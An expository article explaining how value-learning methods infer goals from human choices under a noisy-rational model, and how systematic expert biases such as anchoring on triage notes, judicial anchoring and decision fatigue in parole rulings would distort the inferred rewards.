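# Expert error and the rationality assumptions of value learning

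## How value learning infers goals from choices

Value learning is a family of AI methods for working out what people want from what they do or say they prefer. Engineers use it when they cannot write the goal down. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that has to scramble an egg. Engineers would struggle to define a good result as a formula over the robot's sensor readings, but a person can cook the egg, or at least pick the better of two attempts. Value learning uses such demonstrations and judgements to find a *reward function*, a numerical score for outcomes or actions that represents what the person values. Engineers can then train a machine to score well, including in situations that nobody demonstrated.

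People make mistakes, so inferring their goals from their choices requires an assumption about how they err. The usual assumption is that a person chooses the better option most of the time and otherwise errs at random. Researchers who study doctors and judges at work have reported errors that lean in a particular direction, at particular hours or in particular places. The assumption may therefore fail even for experts, for whom it seems safest because their skill should keep mistakes rare. If it fails, the inferred goals can include these biases.

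### The choice rule

The formal setting comes from the theory of sequential decisions. A *state* is the situation a person faces, an *action* is something the person can do in it, and a *policy* gives the probability of each action in each state. Q(s,a) is the value of taking action a in state s, counting both the immediate reward and the later rewards it leads to. In a one-off decision, Q is the immediate reward. The *demonstrator* is the person whose choices or judgements the method learns from.

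Most methods link value to choice through the *noisy-rational* or *Boltzmann* model:

P(a|s) ∝ exp(β Q(s,a))

The probability that the demonstrator chooses an option is the exponential of β times that option's value, divided by the sum of these exponentials over all the options. The *rationality parameter* β measures how reliably the demonstrator picks the better option. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) explains that the choice is completely random when β is zero, and that the demonstrator becomes certain to choose the best option as β goes to infinity.

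Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) point out in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* that an infinite β makes each choice a hard constraint on the reward function, requiring the chosen option to score at least as high as every alternative. A single mistake would then permanently rule out the true reward function. With a finite β, a mistake is only improbable, and the learner (the algorithm that infers the reward function) can outweigh it with other evidence.

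Inferring a reward function from observed behaviour is *inverse reinforcement learning*, or IRL. Often, though, the data are answers to the question which of two things is better, and inferring a reward function from those is *preference learning*. With two options whose rewards are r1 and r2, the Boltzmann model reduces to

P(1 preferred to 2) = σ(β(r1 − r2)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

Statisticians call this the Bradley–Terry model. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (2023) traces it to Zermelo in 1928. Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952, and psychologists also arrived at it through Luce's choice axiom of 1959. Christiano and colleagues compare it to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference in two players' ratings gives the probability that one beats the other.

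Jeon and colleagues show that the same formula applies to many kinds of human behavior. To apply it, a researcher needs the set of options the person had and a way of matching each option to something the robot would do. A demonstration is a choice among all the paths the person could have shown. Reaching for the off switch is a choice between stopping the robot and letting it carry on. The set of options is easy to get wrong when nobody has written it down, and they warn that such mistakes can make the inferred reward less accurate.

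Several derivations lead to the exponential form, and they explain the randomness differently. Economists have used the same mathematics since the 1980s, calling it dynamic discrete choice. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) compares their version with the machine-learning one. In the economists' version, the person always takes the best option, but part of each option's value is a private shock that outsiders cannot see. If the shocks follow a Gumbel distribution, which is a bell-like curve, the choices look exactly Boltzmann from outside. A common machine-learning version has the person maximise reward plus a bonus for randomness. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that the two versions give the same choice probabilities, so no record of choices can distinguish them. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*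 (2026) instead interprets the model as capturing an inability to optimise the true reward. The difference matters for expert error because, on the economists' reading, a doctor who passes over the apparently better treatment may not have made a mistake.

### Running the rule backwards

*Maximum likelihood* uses the choice rule in reverse, to infer values from behaviour. For each candidate reward function, the learner computes the probability that a demonstrator with those values would have made the recorded choices, and it keeps the candidate that gives the highest probability. Because the model treats the choices as independent, this probability is the product of the probabilities of the individual choices; in practice the algorithm adds their logarithms. A Bayesian learner does nearly the same thing, but it starts with a prior belief about which reward functions are plausible and ends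 with a probability for each. Jeon and colleagues note that the full Bayesian calculation is often intractable, which is one reason many systems use only the single best fit.

For two options a and b the inversion takes one line:

log [P(a|s) / P(b|s)] = β (Q(s,a) − Q(s,b))

The learner computes the log-odds on the left-hand side directly from observed frequencies, then divides by β to get the difference in value. It can recover only differences, because adding five points to every option's value doesn't change the probabilities. Doubling all the values while halving β doesn't change them either, so the learner must fix the scale some other way.

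### Origins of the method

In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out the first algorithms, which assumed that the demonstrator behaves optimally. They found that any given policy is optimal for many reward functions, so they had to add further criteria to pick one. In *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), Ramachandran and Amir replaced the assumption of an infallible expert with the exponential rule. They included a parameter for the degree of confidence in the expert's ability and computed a probability distribution over reward functions. In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2008), Ziebart, Maas and colleagues applied the exponential to whole sequences of actions, so that equally good routes are equally probable and better routes are exponentially more probable. Christiano and colleagues applied learning from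 comparisons to large neural networks in 2017. Their raters compared pairs of clips one to two seconds long, and about an hour of these judgements was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip. Reward models of this type now help to train language assistants.

Ziebart and colleagues tested the noisy-rational model on location data from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, covering more than 100,000 miles of driving over 12 weeks. They fitted weights to 22 features such as road type, speed and sharp turns. On 7,403 held-out trips, the most probable route under the model shared on average 79% of its distance with the route the driver took, compared with 72% for a model that always predicted the fastest route. Rawat and Rust describe a later, much larger application at Google Maps, with 360 million parameters and 110 million trips, which improved a measure of route quality by 16 to 24%.

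These results show that the model predicts drivers' routes well, but they leave open whether its weights reflect what drivers care about. Ziebart and colleagues proved that at the best fit, the average features of the model's routes equal those of the demonstrated routes. The fit therefore reproduces the drivers' average behaviour, whatever its cause. If most drivers in a city avoided a good road out of habit, the fitted model would predict their routes well, and its weights would make that road look undesirable.

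### A worked case: the scan

Kang lists the study of physicians' treatment decisions as one use of these methods. Health economists try to infer the trade-off between risk and benefit from those decisions. A small invented example of this kind is simple enough to work through by hand.

A patient comes to an emergency department short of breath, and the doctor has to decide whether to scan for a blood clot in the lung. Let p be the chance that there is a clot, V the value of finding one, and c the cost of the scan, which covers money, radiation and delay. Not scanning counts as zero. The scan is then worth

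pV − c

If p = 0.2, V = 10 and c = 1, the scan is worth 0.2 × 10 − 1 = 1, so it is the better choice. If β = 1, the doctor orders it with probability σ(1), or 73% of the time.

Suppose a learner observes many such patients, knows p, c and β, and has to infer V. The observed scan rate of 73% has log-odds of 1. Setting 1 = 0.2V − 1 gives V = 10, the true value. The doctor fails to order a worthwhile scan for more than a quarter of these patients, but the learner still infers V correctly because the model predicts failures at that rate.

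A real record is finite. From 100 patients the standard error of the inferred V is about 1.1, and from 10,000 it is about 0.11. Patients who differ in their risk help in another way, as the same doctor's behaviour across several values of p makes clear:

| Chance of a clot (p) | Worth of the scan | Doctor scans | Doctor takes the worse option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | −0.5 | 38% | 38% |
| 0.1 | 0 | 50% | neither is worse |
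| 0.2 | 1 | 73% | 27% |
| 0.3 | 2 | 88% | 12% |
| 0.4 | 3 | 95% | 5% |
| 0.6 | 5 | 99% | under 1% |

The log-odds of scanning are a linear function of p, with slope βV and intercept −βc. A learner who knows c can work out β from the intercept and then V from the slope, without knowing β in advance.

The learner needs to assume that the reward for not scanning is zero. Rawat and Rust call such a reference point an anchor action and describe the assumption as "far from innocuous". If the reward assumed for the anchor action is wrong, the model can fit the choices perfectly and still return the wrong rewards.

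### Noise and systematic bias

Averaging many judgements reduces *noise*, which is error with no common direction, but it does not remove *systematic bias*, which is error that leans one way under given conditions. The Boltzmann model accounts only for noise. In *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) point out that using a fixed β in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a system on people's judgements, amounts to assuming uniform random noise in those judgements.

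Suppose that something unrelated to the patient leads the doctor to act as if every scan were worth half a unit less than it is. For the patient with p = 0.2, the apparent worth falls from 1 to 0.5, and the scan rate from 73% to 62%. A learner that doesn't account for the shift solves 0.5 = 0.2V − 1 and concludes that V = 7.5. The doctor values finding a clot as much as before, so this estimate is a quarter too low. Data from ten thousand patients would narrow the standard error to about 0.1 but leave the estimate centered on 7.5.

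Lowering β to treat the biased doctor as less reliable cannot reproduce this bias across patients. A lower β moves every scan rate towards one half, while the bias reduces every rate. With the true V of 10, β = 0.5 matches the biased doctor's scan rate of 62% at p = 0.2. For the patient with p = 0.05, however, it predicts a rate of 44%, while the biased doctor scans 27% of the time.

### Four predictions that field data can test

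With β constant, the noisy-rational model makes definite claims about behaviour, and each can fail separately.

Under the noise model, a demonstrator with any β above zero chooses the better of two options more than half the time, because σ(x) exceeds one half whenever x is positive. If experts choose the worse option more than half the time under some condition, this kind of noise cannot explain it, since even the noisiest demonstrator chooses each option half the time. A bias can explain it if the bias outweighs the true difference in value. In the scan example, any shift of more than one unit against scanning would make the doctor's usual choice wrong for the patient with p = 0.2.

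Errors should also become rarer as the stakes of the choice grow, and at a known rate: with β = 1, each extra unit of difference in value divides the odds of an error by about 2.7. Christiano and colleagues had to relax this assumption in their own system, because people have a constant rate of error that does not fall to zero however large the difference. They assumed that a rater answers at random 10% of the time. Half of those random answers are right by luck, so the error rate never falls below 5%. With the same allowance, the doctor in the example would miss nearly 6% of the scans at p = 0.6 instead of fewer than 1%. The correction is modest, and the errors it adds are still noise, since they favour neither option. The raters were contractors who spent three to five seconds on an average query, so the 10% figure may not carry over to a physician with a patient in the room.

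Only β and the values of the options enter the formula, so features that have no bearing on value cannot affect the predicted choice. Two patients with the same p, V and c must have the same chance of a scan, regardless of the time of day, the region or which line of the notes the doctor reads first. Ramachandran and Amir explicitly assume that the expert's policy does not change with time or with what the expert did and saw earlier. Of the four predictions, this is the most direct to check against hospital or court records, but also the easiest to get wrong, because the hour may matter for good reasons. For instance, sicker patients may come at night, or a queue for the scanner may raise c. The shape of any effect is also informative. If tiredness only made a doctor less reliable, scan rates late in a shift would drift towards one half from both sides. A β that varies with the hour could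 account for that pattern, but not for all the rates falling together.

Finally, errors should be independent. Ramachandran and Amir multiply the probabilities of the separate choices, and the shrinking standard errors in the scan example rely on the same step. Laidlaw and Dragan (2022) argue in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* that noisy-rational models fail when a person's deviations from the best action are consistent over time. A doctor who repeats one misjudgement a hundred times provides far less evidence than one who makes a hundred independent errors. The same is true of colleagues whose shared training leads them to the same misjudgement. If five doctors independently assess the patient with p = 0.2, each with a 73% chance of choosing the scan, the majority is right 88% of the time; with 25 doctors, it is right about 99% of the time. If all 25 share a bias of one and a half units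 against scanning, each chooses the scan only 38% of the time, and the majority is wrong about 90% of the time.

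## How early information anchors expert decisions

*Anchoring* is the tendency to keep a judgement too close to the information that came first. *Significance testing as perverse probabilistic reasoning* defines it in terms of probability, as a final estimate that stays inappropriately close to a starting value. *Blind or Biased?* (Englich, 2006) describes the best-known demonstration, which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1974. People spun a wheel of fortune that stopped at 10 or 65, then judged whether the percentage of African nations in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number. Their own best estimates then leaned towards the number on the wheel.

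An anchored doctor may have the same values as other doctors and still choose differently, because the choice depends on how likely the doctor thinks a clot is as well as on the value of finding one. A value-learning algorithm that has data only on the choices can wrongly infer that the doctor's values differ when only the belief does.

### Heart failure in the triage note

Ly, Shekelle and Song (2023), in *Evidence for Anchoring Bias During Physician Decision-Making*, looked for anchoring in the records of 104 US Veterans Affairs hospitals and clinics from 2011 to 2018. All the patients had congestive heart failure, in which the heart pumps poorly, and came to an emergency department short of breath. Heart failure can cause breathlessness, but so can a blood clot in the lung (a pulmonary embolism).

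Before the doctor sees the patient, a triage nurse records a short reason for the visit. In most of the 108,019 visits, the nurse wrote something like "shortness of breath". In 4.1% of visits, the nurse also mentioned heart failure, as in "SOB/CHF". Every patient already had a heart failure diagnosis, so the mention added nothing to the medical history.

Ly and colleagues counted a patient as tested for a clot if the doctor ordered a D-dimer blood test, a contrast CT scan of the chest, a ventilation/perfusion scan of the lungs, or an ultrasound of the legs. They adjusted for age, heart rate, oxygen level, recent cancer and surgery, earlier clots, and the severity and duration of the heart failure. They also compared visits to the same physician, so the result could not come from some doctors being more cautious than others.

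| Adjusted outcome | Note mentions heart failure | Note does not | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tested for a clot | 8.8% | 13.4% | −4.6 points (−5.7 to −3.5) |
| Minutes from arrival to test, if tested | 90.4 | 74.9 | +15.5 (5.7 to 25.3) |
| Tested for heart failure (BNP blood test) | 78.0% | 71.1% | +6.9 points (4.3 to 9.4) |
| Clot diagnosed in the emergency department | 0.08% | 0.23% | −0.15 points (−0.23 to −0.08) |
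| Clot diagnosed within 30 days | 1.2% | 1.1% | +0.06 points (−0.23 to 0.36) |

When the note mentioned heart failure, doctors tested about a third fewer patients for a clot and took longer to begin testing. Emergency doctors caught about one in fifteen of the clots found within 30 days, including those found during the visit, compared with about one in five when the note did not mention heart failure. Ly and colleagues conclude that the mention delayed diagnosis, though they do not know whether the delay harmed anyone.

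The case for calling this an error rests on the 30-day rates. If a mention of heart failure marked patients at lower risk, fewer of them should have been diagnosed with clots over the following month, but the rates were nearly equal. However, clots were rare, with only about 45 in the group whose notes mentioned heart failure. The interval runs from a risk about a fifth lower than in the other group to one about a third higher, and a risk at the low end could justify part of the drop in testing. The 30-day count also omits clots that nobody diagnosed. Since doctors tested the group with the mention less, that omission would tend to understate its risk, which favours the anchoring interpretation.

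The main objection is that nurses did not write these notes at random. Walsh-Blackmore, who reviewed the study for the medical digest JournalFeed, points out how much the two groups differed before adjustment. Patients without the mention more often had a fast heart rate (21.2% against 13.7%), recent cancer (16.0% against 12.8%) and a previous clot (12.6% against 11.1%), all reasons to suspect a new clot. Patients with the mention had more often been in hospital for worsening heart failure (43.6% against 25.5%). Walsh-Blackmore adds that some of the tests have uses other than finding clots in the lung.

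Adjusting for the recorded differences narrowed the testing gap only from 5.2 points to 4.6, and a smaller matched sample gave similar results. Adjustment cannot account for information missing from the records, and Ly and colleagues give the examples of swelling in both legs, coughing up blood, or a nurse's knowledge that this patient keeps coming back with the same heart trouble. They also consider that patients who blame their heart may say so to both the nurse and the doctor, in which case the doctor is responding to the conversation rather than the note. For a learner, it hardly matters whether an uninformative cue arrives on a screen or in conversation. Hidden clinical signs matter much more, because a doctor who responds to them is not making a mistake, and distinguishing that response from an error takes further tests for hidden information.

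### Judges, dice and random numbers

An experimenter can remove this objection by assigning the cue at random. *Playing dice with criminal sentences* (Englich, Mussweiler and Strack, 2006) did this with German legal professionals. In one experiment, judges and prosecutors with an average of 13 years' experience read about a woman who had stolen from a supermarket for the twelfth time. They saw a prosecutor's demand for either three or nine months on probation and were told that the number was random. They judged whether the demand was too low, too high or about right, and then chose a sentence. Those who saw the nine-month demand gave longer sentences.

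Some participants might not have believed that the number was random, so in the next experiment participants produced it themselves by throwing dice, which the researchers had loaded to give the same two demands. Of them, 79% called the number irrelevant to their decision, yet their sentences were still longer when the number was higher. Englich's review makes clear that the people who threw the dice were junior lawyers with some first experience of criminal cases, although Kahneman describes them in a popular account as judges with more than fifteen years on the bench.

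The group's other experiments did use experienced judges. *Anchoring effect*, by Mussweiler, Englich and Strack, describes one in which a computer science student played the prosecutor and demanded either 12 or 34 months. Judges who considered the higher demand gave sentences almost 8 months longer, a difference of more than a third of the 22-month gap between the demands. According to Englich, the experienced judges in this series were as biased as junior lawyers and differed only in feeling more certain of their sentences.

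These experiments were small and used written cases. The one with the announced random demand had 39 participants, and the one with dice had 52. Bystranowski, Janik and colleagues (2021), in *Anchoring Effect in Legal Decision-Making*, pooled 29 studies with 8,549 participants, about a quarter of them legal professionals or law students. They measured each effect as d, the difference between two group averages divided by the spread of individual answers. Seeing an anchor rather than none moved decisions by d = 0.58, and seeing a high anchor rather than a low one moved them by 0.91. Correcting for journals' tendency to publish positive results reduced these figures to 0.40 and 0.62. Professionals anchored slightly less than laypeople in both kinds of study, but the differences were too small to distinguish from chance.

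Bystranowski and colleagues found sizeable effects even for anchors with no legal relevance, with d = 0.52 when they compared an anchor with no anchor and d = 0.72 when they compared high anchors with low ones, before any correction for publication bias. These anchors included dice rolls, but also a journalist's question, a heckler's shout and awards in unrelated cases, and participants may have read some meaning into the latter three.

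The largest review, Schley and Weingarten's *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, gives more reason to doubt that random numbers anchor people's judgments. It pooled 2,601 effects from across the social and behavioural sciences and found a large average effect (0.825 on a scale close to d), which stayed large after correction for extensive publication bias. But it reports reduced or null effects for random numbers, for numbers that people merely happened to see, and when participants had incentives. Random numbers are the cleanest test of anchoring because nobody has a good reason to follow them, but the effect also seems to be weakest for them.

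A nurse's triage note looks informative, unlike a random number, so the dice experiment does not prove that emergency doctors anchor on triage notes. For the same reason, doubts about random numbers do not count against the triage finding. In *A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators*, a preregistered experiment with 1,968 participants, anchors that were less diagnostic of the right answer pulled estimates less, which supports this distinction. Incentives had small or null effects, contrary to Schley and Weingarten. People who felt they knew more about the subject anchored less, so the German results on experience may not hold everywhere.

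### When an early cue deserves weight

Doctors should use what the nurse tells them if it is informative. Under Bayes' rule, a doctor should multiply the odds of a clot by the ratio of how often nurses write such a note for patients with a clot to how often they write it for patients without one. In the scan example, a fall in p from 0.2 to 0.1 takes the odds from 1:4 to 1:9. The note would justify that fall if nurses wrote it four-ninths as often for patients with a clot as for patients without one. The notes of a nurse who is good at recognising worsening heart failure might come close to that ratio.

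The triage data suggest that these nurses did not. After adjustment, the clot rates were nearly the same with and without the mention, so nurses wrote it about equally often for patients who had a clot and patients who didn't. At the favourable end of the interval, they wrote it about four-fifths as often for patients with a clot as for those without one. The adjusted comparison is the right one because the doctor already knows the patient's heart rate and history, and would count them twice by also treating the note as a sign of them.

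A plaintiff who asks for more money may have suffered more, so judges and jurors have some reason to follow the claim. But in an experiment by Chapman and Bornstein, cited by Bystranowski and colleagues, larger claims raised awards without changing how severe people thought the harm was. Anchors can even improve judgement. Martínez and Martínez (2026) argue in *Distinguishing anchoring from confirmation bias in diagnostic vignette studies* that starting doctors from a disease's actual frequency makes their estimates more accurate, because people otherwise tend to ignore such frequencies.

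Lack of time might also excuse a doctor whose estimate stays near the first number. Röseler, Incerti and colleagues (2025), in *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, mention experiments by Lieder and others in which people relied more on anchors when they had more to lose by taking their time. If emergency doctors behave this way, part of their apparent error is a sensible way to save effort. But in Röseler and colleagues' own four preregistered studies of 898 people, time pressure did not strengthen anchoring. This result also counts against the oldest explanation of the bias, that people adjust away from the anchor step by step and stop too soon. If that were right, hurried people should stop even sooner and end up closer to the anchor.

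### Anchoring and confirmation bias

*Confirmation bias* is the habit of seeking and favouring evidence for a hypothesis one already holds. According to Martínez and Martínez, anchoring gives a first cue too much weight at the start of a judgement, while confirmation bias affects how people handle later evidence. Confirmation bias requires a hypothesis, whereas even a meaningless number can anchor an estimate. "Heart failure" is a hypothesis, so the triage note could trigger either bias, or both.

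Martínez and Martínez suggest looking at which tests doctors order. Mainly requesting tests that could support the favoured diagnosis, and neglecting those that could support a rival, is typical of confirmation bias. Ly and colleagues found a similar pattern. When the note mentioned heart failure, doctors ordered more BNP tests, which help to detect worsening heart failure, and fewer tests for clots. This is at most suggestive of confirmation bias, because a doctor who thought heart failure more likely and a clot less likely from the start would order the same tests. To separate the biases, Martínez and Martínez propose experiments that vary whether the cue is neutral or suggests a disease, and whether doctors form a hypothesis before or after receiving it.

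The distinction changes what a learner should expect after more evidence. Suppose a new finding makes the odds of a clot four times higher. A doctor who correctly started at p = 0.2 moves to 0.5. In the simplest version of anchoring, the doctor starts at 0.1 but reads the finding correctly, and moves to 0.31. If the doctor also has confirmation bias and treats the finding as only doubling the odds, the estimate rises only to 0.18. With V = 10, c = 1 and β = 1, the three doctors would scan 98%, 89% and 69% of such patients. Strong evidence largely corrects for a bad starting point, but much less so if the doctor also discounts the evidence.

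### Stated numbers and actual choices

Treating anchoring as a shifted belief assumes that the anchor changes the probability the doctor acts on. Brewer, Chapman and colleagues tested something close to this in *The Influence of Irrelevant Anchors on the Judgments and Choices of Doctors* (2007). They asked 191 Iowa physicians to estimate the chance that hypothetical patients had a clot in the lung and then to plan their treatment. The estimates averaged 23% after an irrelevant low number and 53% after an irrelevant high one, but the treatment choices did not differ. Making the doctors accountable did not reduce the effect on their estimates.

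One explanation is that the anchor changed the doctors' estimates, but both estimates were high enough to call for the same action. In the scan example, a scan is worth ordering whenever p exceeds c/V, or 10%. A doctor with β = 1 would still scan 79% of the time at p = 0.23 and 99% of the time at p = 0.53. A more reliable doctor with β = 3 would scan 98% and nearly 100% of the time, a difference that a study of this size could easily miss.

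Anchors may also change experts' answers without changing their beliefs. Bystranowski and colleagues describe the *scale distortion theory*, on which an anchor changes how people translate an impression into a number but not the impression itself. A doctor might then say 23% or 53%, depending on the anchor, while being equally worried about the same patient. Röseler and colleagues found a related pattern in a letter-counting task, where the anchoring effect disappeared when participants chose between two options instead of typing a number.

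This would help learners that use choices, but it would undermine the obvious repair of asking doctors what probability they had in mind. Suppose a doctor acts on p = 0.23 but says 53% because of an anchor. The doctor scans 79% of such patients, giving log-odds of 1.3. A learner that uses the stated 53% solves 1.3 = 0.53V − 1 and gets V = 4.3, less than half the true value of 10.

In the triage study, by contrast, the decisions themselves differed, perhaps because the cue was a colleague's diagnosis rather than an irrelevant number. If the differences in testing do reflect anchoring, a change in the doctors' beliefs describes them better than a distorted response scale, since no doctor had to state a number.

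Random error and anchoring may also grow together. *Noise Increases Anchoring Effects* reports 11 preregistered experiments in which 3,552 adults judged quantities such as hotel prices and numbers of dots. Anchors had more effect on judgements of larger quantities, which are harder to judge precisely. If the same holds for clinical risk, clinicians' choices will be both noisiest and most biased for the patients whose risk is hardest to judge.

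### What a learner infers from anchored choices

In the earlier patient example, p = 0.2, V = 10 and c = 1. If the note makes the doctor act as if p were 0.1, the scan seems to be worth 0.1 × 10 − 1 = 0, so with β = 1 the doctor orders it half the time instead of 73% of the time. A learner that uses the patient's actual risk, and assumes the doctor does too, sets the observed log-odds of zero equal to 0.2V − 1 and infers V = 5, half the true value.

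In general, if the doctor acts on a probability p′ while the learner assumes p, the learner infers

V̂ = V × p′/p

because the belief and the value enter the choice only as a product. As with any systematic bias, more data only make the learner surer of the wrong number: a 95% interval runs from about 3 to 7 with 100 patients and from 4.8 to 5.2 with 10,000.

Observing patients at different levels of risk, which allowed the learner to work out β in the unbiased case, does not expose the problem. Suppose the note halves the doctor's estimate for every patient:

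| Actual chance of a clot | Chance the doctor acts on | Scan rate without anchoring | Scan rate with anchoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 50% | 38% |
| 0.15 | 0.075 | 62% | 44% |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 73% | 50% |
| 0.3 | 0.15 | 88% | 62% |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 95% | 73% |

The log-odds of the anchored scan rates still form a straight line against the actual risk, with a slope of 5 and an intercept of −1. The learner calculates β = 1 and V = 5 and finds no misfit. If the note instead subtracts 0.1 from every estimate, the line has a slope of 10 and an intercept of −2. The learner again calculates V = 5, but with β = 2, so it also overestimates the doctor's reliability.

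Anchoring violates the prediction that features with no bearing on value cannot affect the choice. Two patients with the same p, V and c have different chances of a scan because a nurse added a word to one of the notes. A strong enough anchor also violates the prediction that the demonstrator picks the better option more than half the time. At an actual risk of 0.15, the scan is worth ordering, but the anchored doctor orders it only 44% of the time. The triage study cannot show whether anchoring affects real doctors this strongly, because its records do not show for which patients testing was the better choice. Independence may also fail when several doctors read the same note before giving their opinions.

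A learner that records the wording of the notes can detect the difference in scan rates but still misinterpret it. If its reward function can depend on the note, it will fit V = 10 for patients whose nurses didn't mention heart failure and V = 5 for patients whose nurses did. These values predict every scan rate correctly, but they imply that doctors care less about clots in the second group. To infer V = 10 for both groups, the learner needs a model that represents the anchor's effect on doctors' beliefs separately from their values.

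The shift in this example is larger than the one in the triage study. There, testing fell from 13.4% to 8.8%, which lowers the log-odds by about 0.47, compared with 1 in the example. For the patient with p = 0.2, a shift of 0.47 would lead the learner to infer V = 7.6. The cue was also uncommon. If 4.1% of notes carried the anchor, even the example's larger shift would lower the estimate based on the pooled records from 10 to only about 9.8. If half of the notes carried it, the estimate would fall to about 7.4.

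The harm also depends on how engineers use the inferred value. A machine that acts on V = 10 orders a scan whenever the risk exceeds 10%, while one that acts on V = 5 orders a scan only when the risk exceeds 20%. If engineers inferred V = 5 from the anchored records and applied it to everyone, the machine would not order scans for any patient whose risk was between 10% and 20%, including those whose notes never mentioned heart failure.

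## Fatigue and time of day

Tiredness could affect every decision an expert makes late in a shift. *Decision fatigue* is the idea that making decisions tires people mentally and makes their later decisions worse. Studies of it often fail to separate the time of day, a case's place in the queue, and the mental effort an expert has put in since last resting. Only the effort should cause fatigue. Researchers use time of day or place in the queue as a substitute because both are easier to record and effort usually increases with them, but either can change decisions for other reasons. For instance, a court may leave the weakest cases until last.

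A lower β can describe experts who become less consistent when tired, but not those who become more likely to skip a test or refuse a request.

### Cancer screening through the clinic day

*Association of Primary Care Clinic Appointment Time With Clinician Ordering* (Hsiang, Mehta and colleagues, 2019) compared appointments at different hours in 33 primary care practices. The patients included 19,254 eligible for breast cancer screening and 33,468 eligible for colorectal cancer screening. Clinicians ordered fewer of these tests as the day went on, and patients completed fewer.

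Guidelines recommend the tests regardless of appointment time, so their value to the patient should not depend on the hour. But fatigue is only one possible reason for the decline. People who book late appointments may be busier and more likely to refuse a test. A clinician who is running late may also postpone non-urgent tasks for the sake of patients still waiting.

Nor does a falling rate prove a bias unless it drops below one half, since a lower β would also reduce a high rate.

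### Parole rulings between meals

The most famous evidence for decision fatigue comes from parole hearings in Israel. Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso (2011), in *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions*, studied 1,112 rulings by eight judges with an average of more than 22 years' experience. Each judge heard between 14 and 35 cases a day, at about six minutes each, with breaks for a late-morning snack and lunch that divided the day into three sessions. At the start of a session, the judges ruled for the prisoner about 65% of the time. The rate fell to nearly zero by the end of the session and returned to about 65% after the break.

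Most of the prisoners wanted parole, and others wanted a change in their conditions, such as the removal of a tracking device. Danziger and colleagues counted a postponement as a refusal because it left the prisoner's situation unchanged, and postponements made up nearly half of all refusals. The pattern held after they adjusted for the severity of the crime, the time served, previous imprisonments and access to a rehabilitation programme.

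Noise alone could not produce this pattern, because it would have raised the judges' overall rate of favourable rulings, 36%, towards one half. Danziger and colleagues suggest that tired judges fall back on the status quo, which keeps the prisoner in prison. Refusing also seems to take less work. Favourable rulings took 7.4 minutes on average, compared with 5.2 for unfavourable ones, and their written verdicts were nearly twice as long.

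A case's place in the queue and the number of minutes since the break both predicted refusals, but when Danziger and colleagues put both measures into one model, only the place in the queue predicted them. They took this as a hint that deciding cases tires judges more than the passage of time does. The evidence for this is weak because the two measures were closely correlated (0.72). The researchers did not measure the judges' tiredness, and because every break included food, they could not separate the effect of eating from that of resting.

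The size of the fall depends partly on how many cases the graph includes. The published graph covers the first 95% of cases in each session, and its last points come from the few sessions that ran long. With only the first 80% of cases, the fall is about 45 percentage points instead of 65.

Danziger and colleagues asked 16 parole board members (judges, criminologists and social workers) to pick the description that best matched the boards' rulings. None picked the pattern in the data, and 15 said that the order of cases made no difference. If they are typical, a value-learning system could not discover such a bias by asking the experts.

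### Lawyers, long cases and the end of a session

If weaker cases tended to come later, the judges could have been right to refuse more of them. Danziger and colleagues argued that the order depended mostly on when a prisoner's lawyer arrived, and that judges learned the details of a case only when it came before them. Weinshall-Margel and Shapard disputed this in a reply published the same year. They interviewed people involved in the hearings, including a judge, and reported that prisoners without a lawyer usually went last in each session and won parole less often. They also reported that boards tried to finish all the cases from one prison before a break.

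Danziger and colleagues replied that the decline persisted when they controlled for legal representation. Glöckner (2016) points out in *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited* that they did not report whether the decline was as large with this control as without it.

Glöckner's main concern was the size of the effect. A fall from 65% to 5% divides the odds of a favourable ruling by 35, which corresponds to d = 1.96, more than twice the usual threshold for a large effect. Laboratory studies of mental depletion have found much smaller effects. In a replication by 23 laboratories with 2,142 participants, the effect was d = 0.04 and indistinguishable from zero. Real work may be more exhausting than a laboratory task, but the gap led Glöckner to look for another cause.

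The proposed cause is time management. Glöckner simulated a judge who made no errors and heard 10,000 cases in random order, of which 36% deserved a favourable ruling. As in the real hearings, the favourable cases took longer on average. Sessions lasted up to an hour, and the judge moved any case that would overrun to the start of the next session. With five minutes left, 46% of the unfavourable cases would still fit but only 12% of the favourable ones, so about 13% of the cases the judge could still hear would be favourable. The favourable rate fell steeply through each session, although the order of cases had no influence on any ruling. The long cases held over also raised the favourable rate at the start of the next session.

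This explanation requires judges to guess roughly how long the next case will take, perhaps from the thickness of the file. When the simulated judge had no such foresight, the decline disappeared. A smaller decline of about 15 points returned when Glöckner dropped the last 5% of cases in each session, as in the published graph, and let each ruling depend slightly on the one before.

Glöckner estimates that these mechanisms could cause a fall of 15 to 45 points. They do not easily explain why the first prisoners of the day did so well, because judges would rarely postpone a case until the next day. The simulated sessions also started with a favourable rate of about 45%, compared with 65% in the real sessions.

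Newer data from the same setting suggest that the decline is real but smaller than first reported. *Early Release via Parole and Recidivism* (Meier, Levav and colleagues, 2025) analysed 804 parole rulings from 2005, 2006 and 2008. Approvals fell from 60% to around 30% as a session went on, about half the original fall. With controls for the judge and the details of the case, each later place in the queue reduced the chance of parole by 1.4 percentage points. Two of the four researchers, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, also co-wrote the original study, so this is not an independent replication.

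Meier and colleagues tested both objections. They confirmed that prisoners heard later were less likely to have lawyers, and found that prisoners with lawyers had an 18-point higher chance of parole. The other characteristics they checked did not vary reliably with the order of cases. They reweighted the data to balance legal representation, also analysed prisoners with and without lawyers separately, and concluded that lawyers did not explain the decline. Glöckner's account implies that hearings should be longer at the start of a session than at the end, but their length hardly changed. Leaving out the last three cases of each session, or the first three, made the decline smaller but did not remove it.

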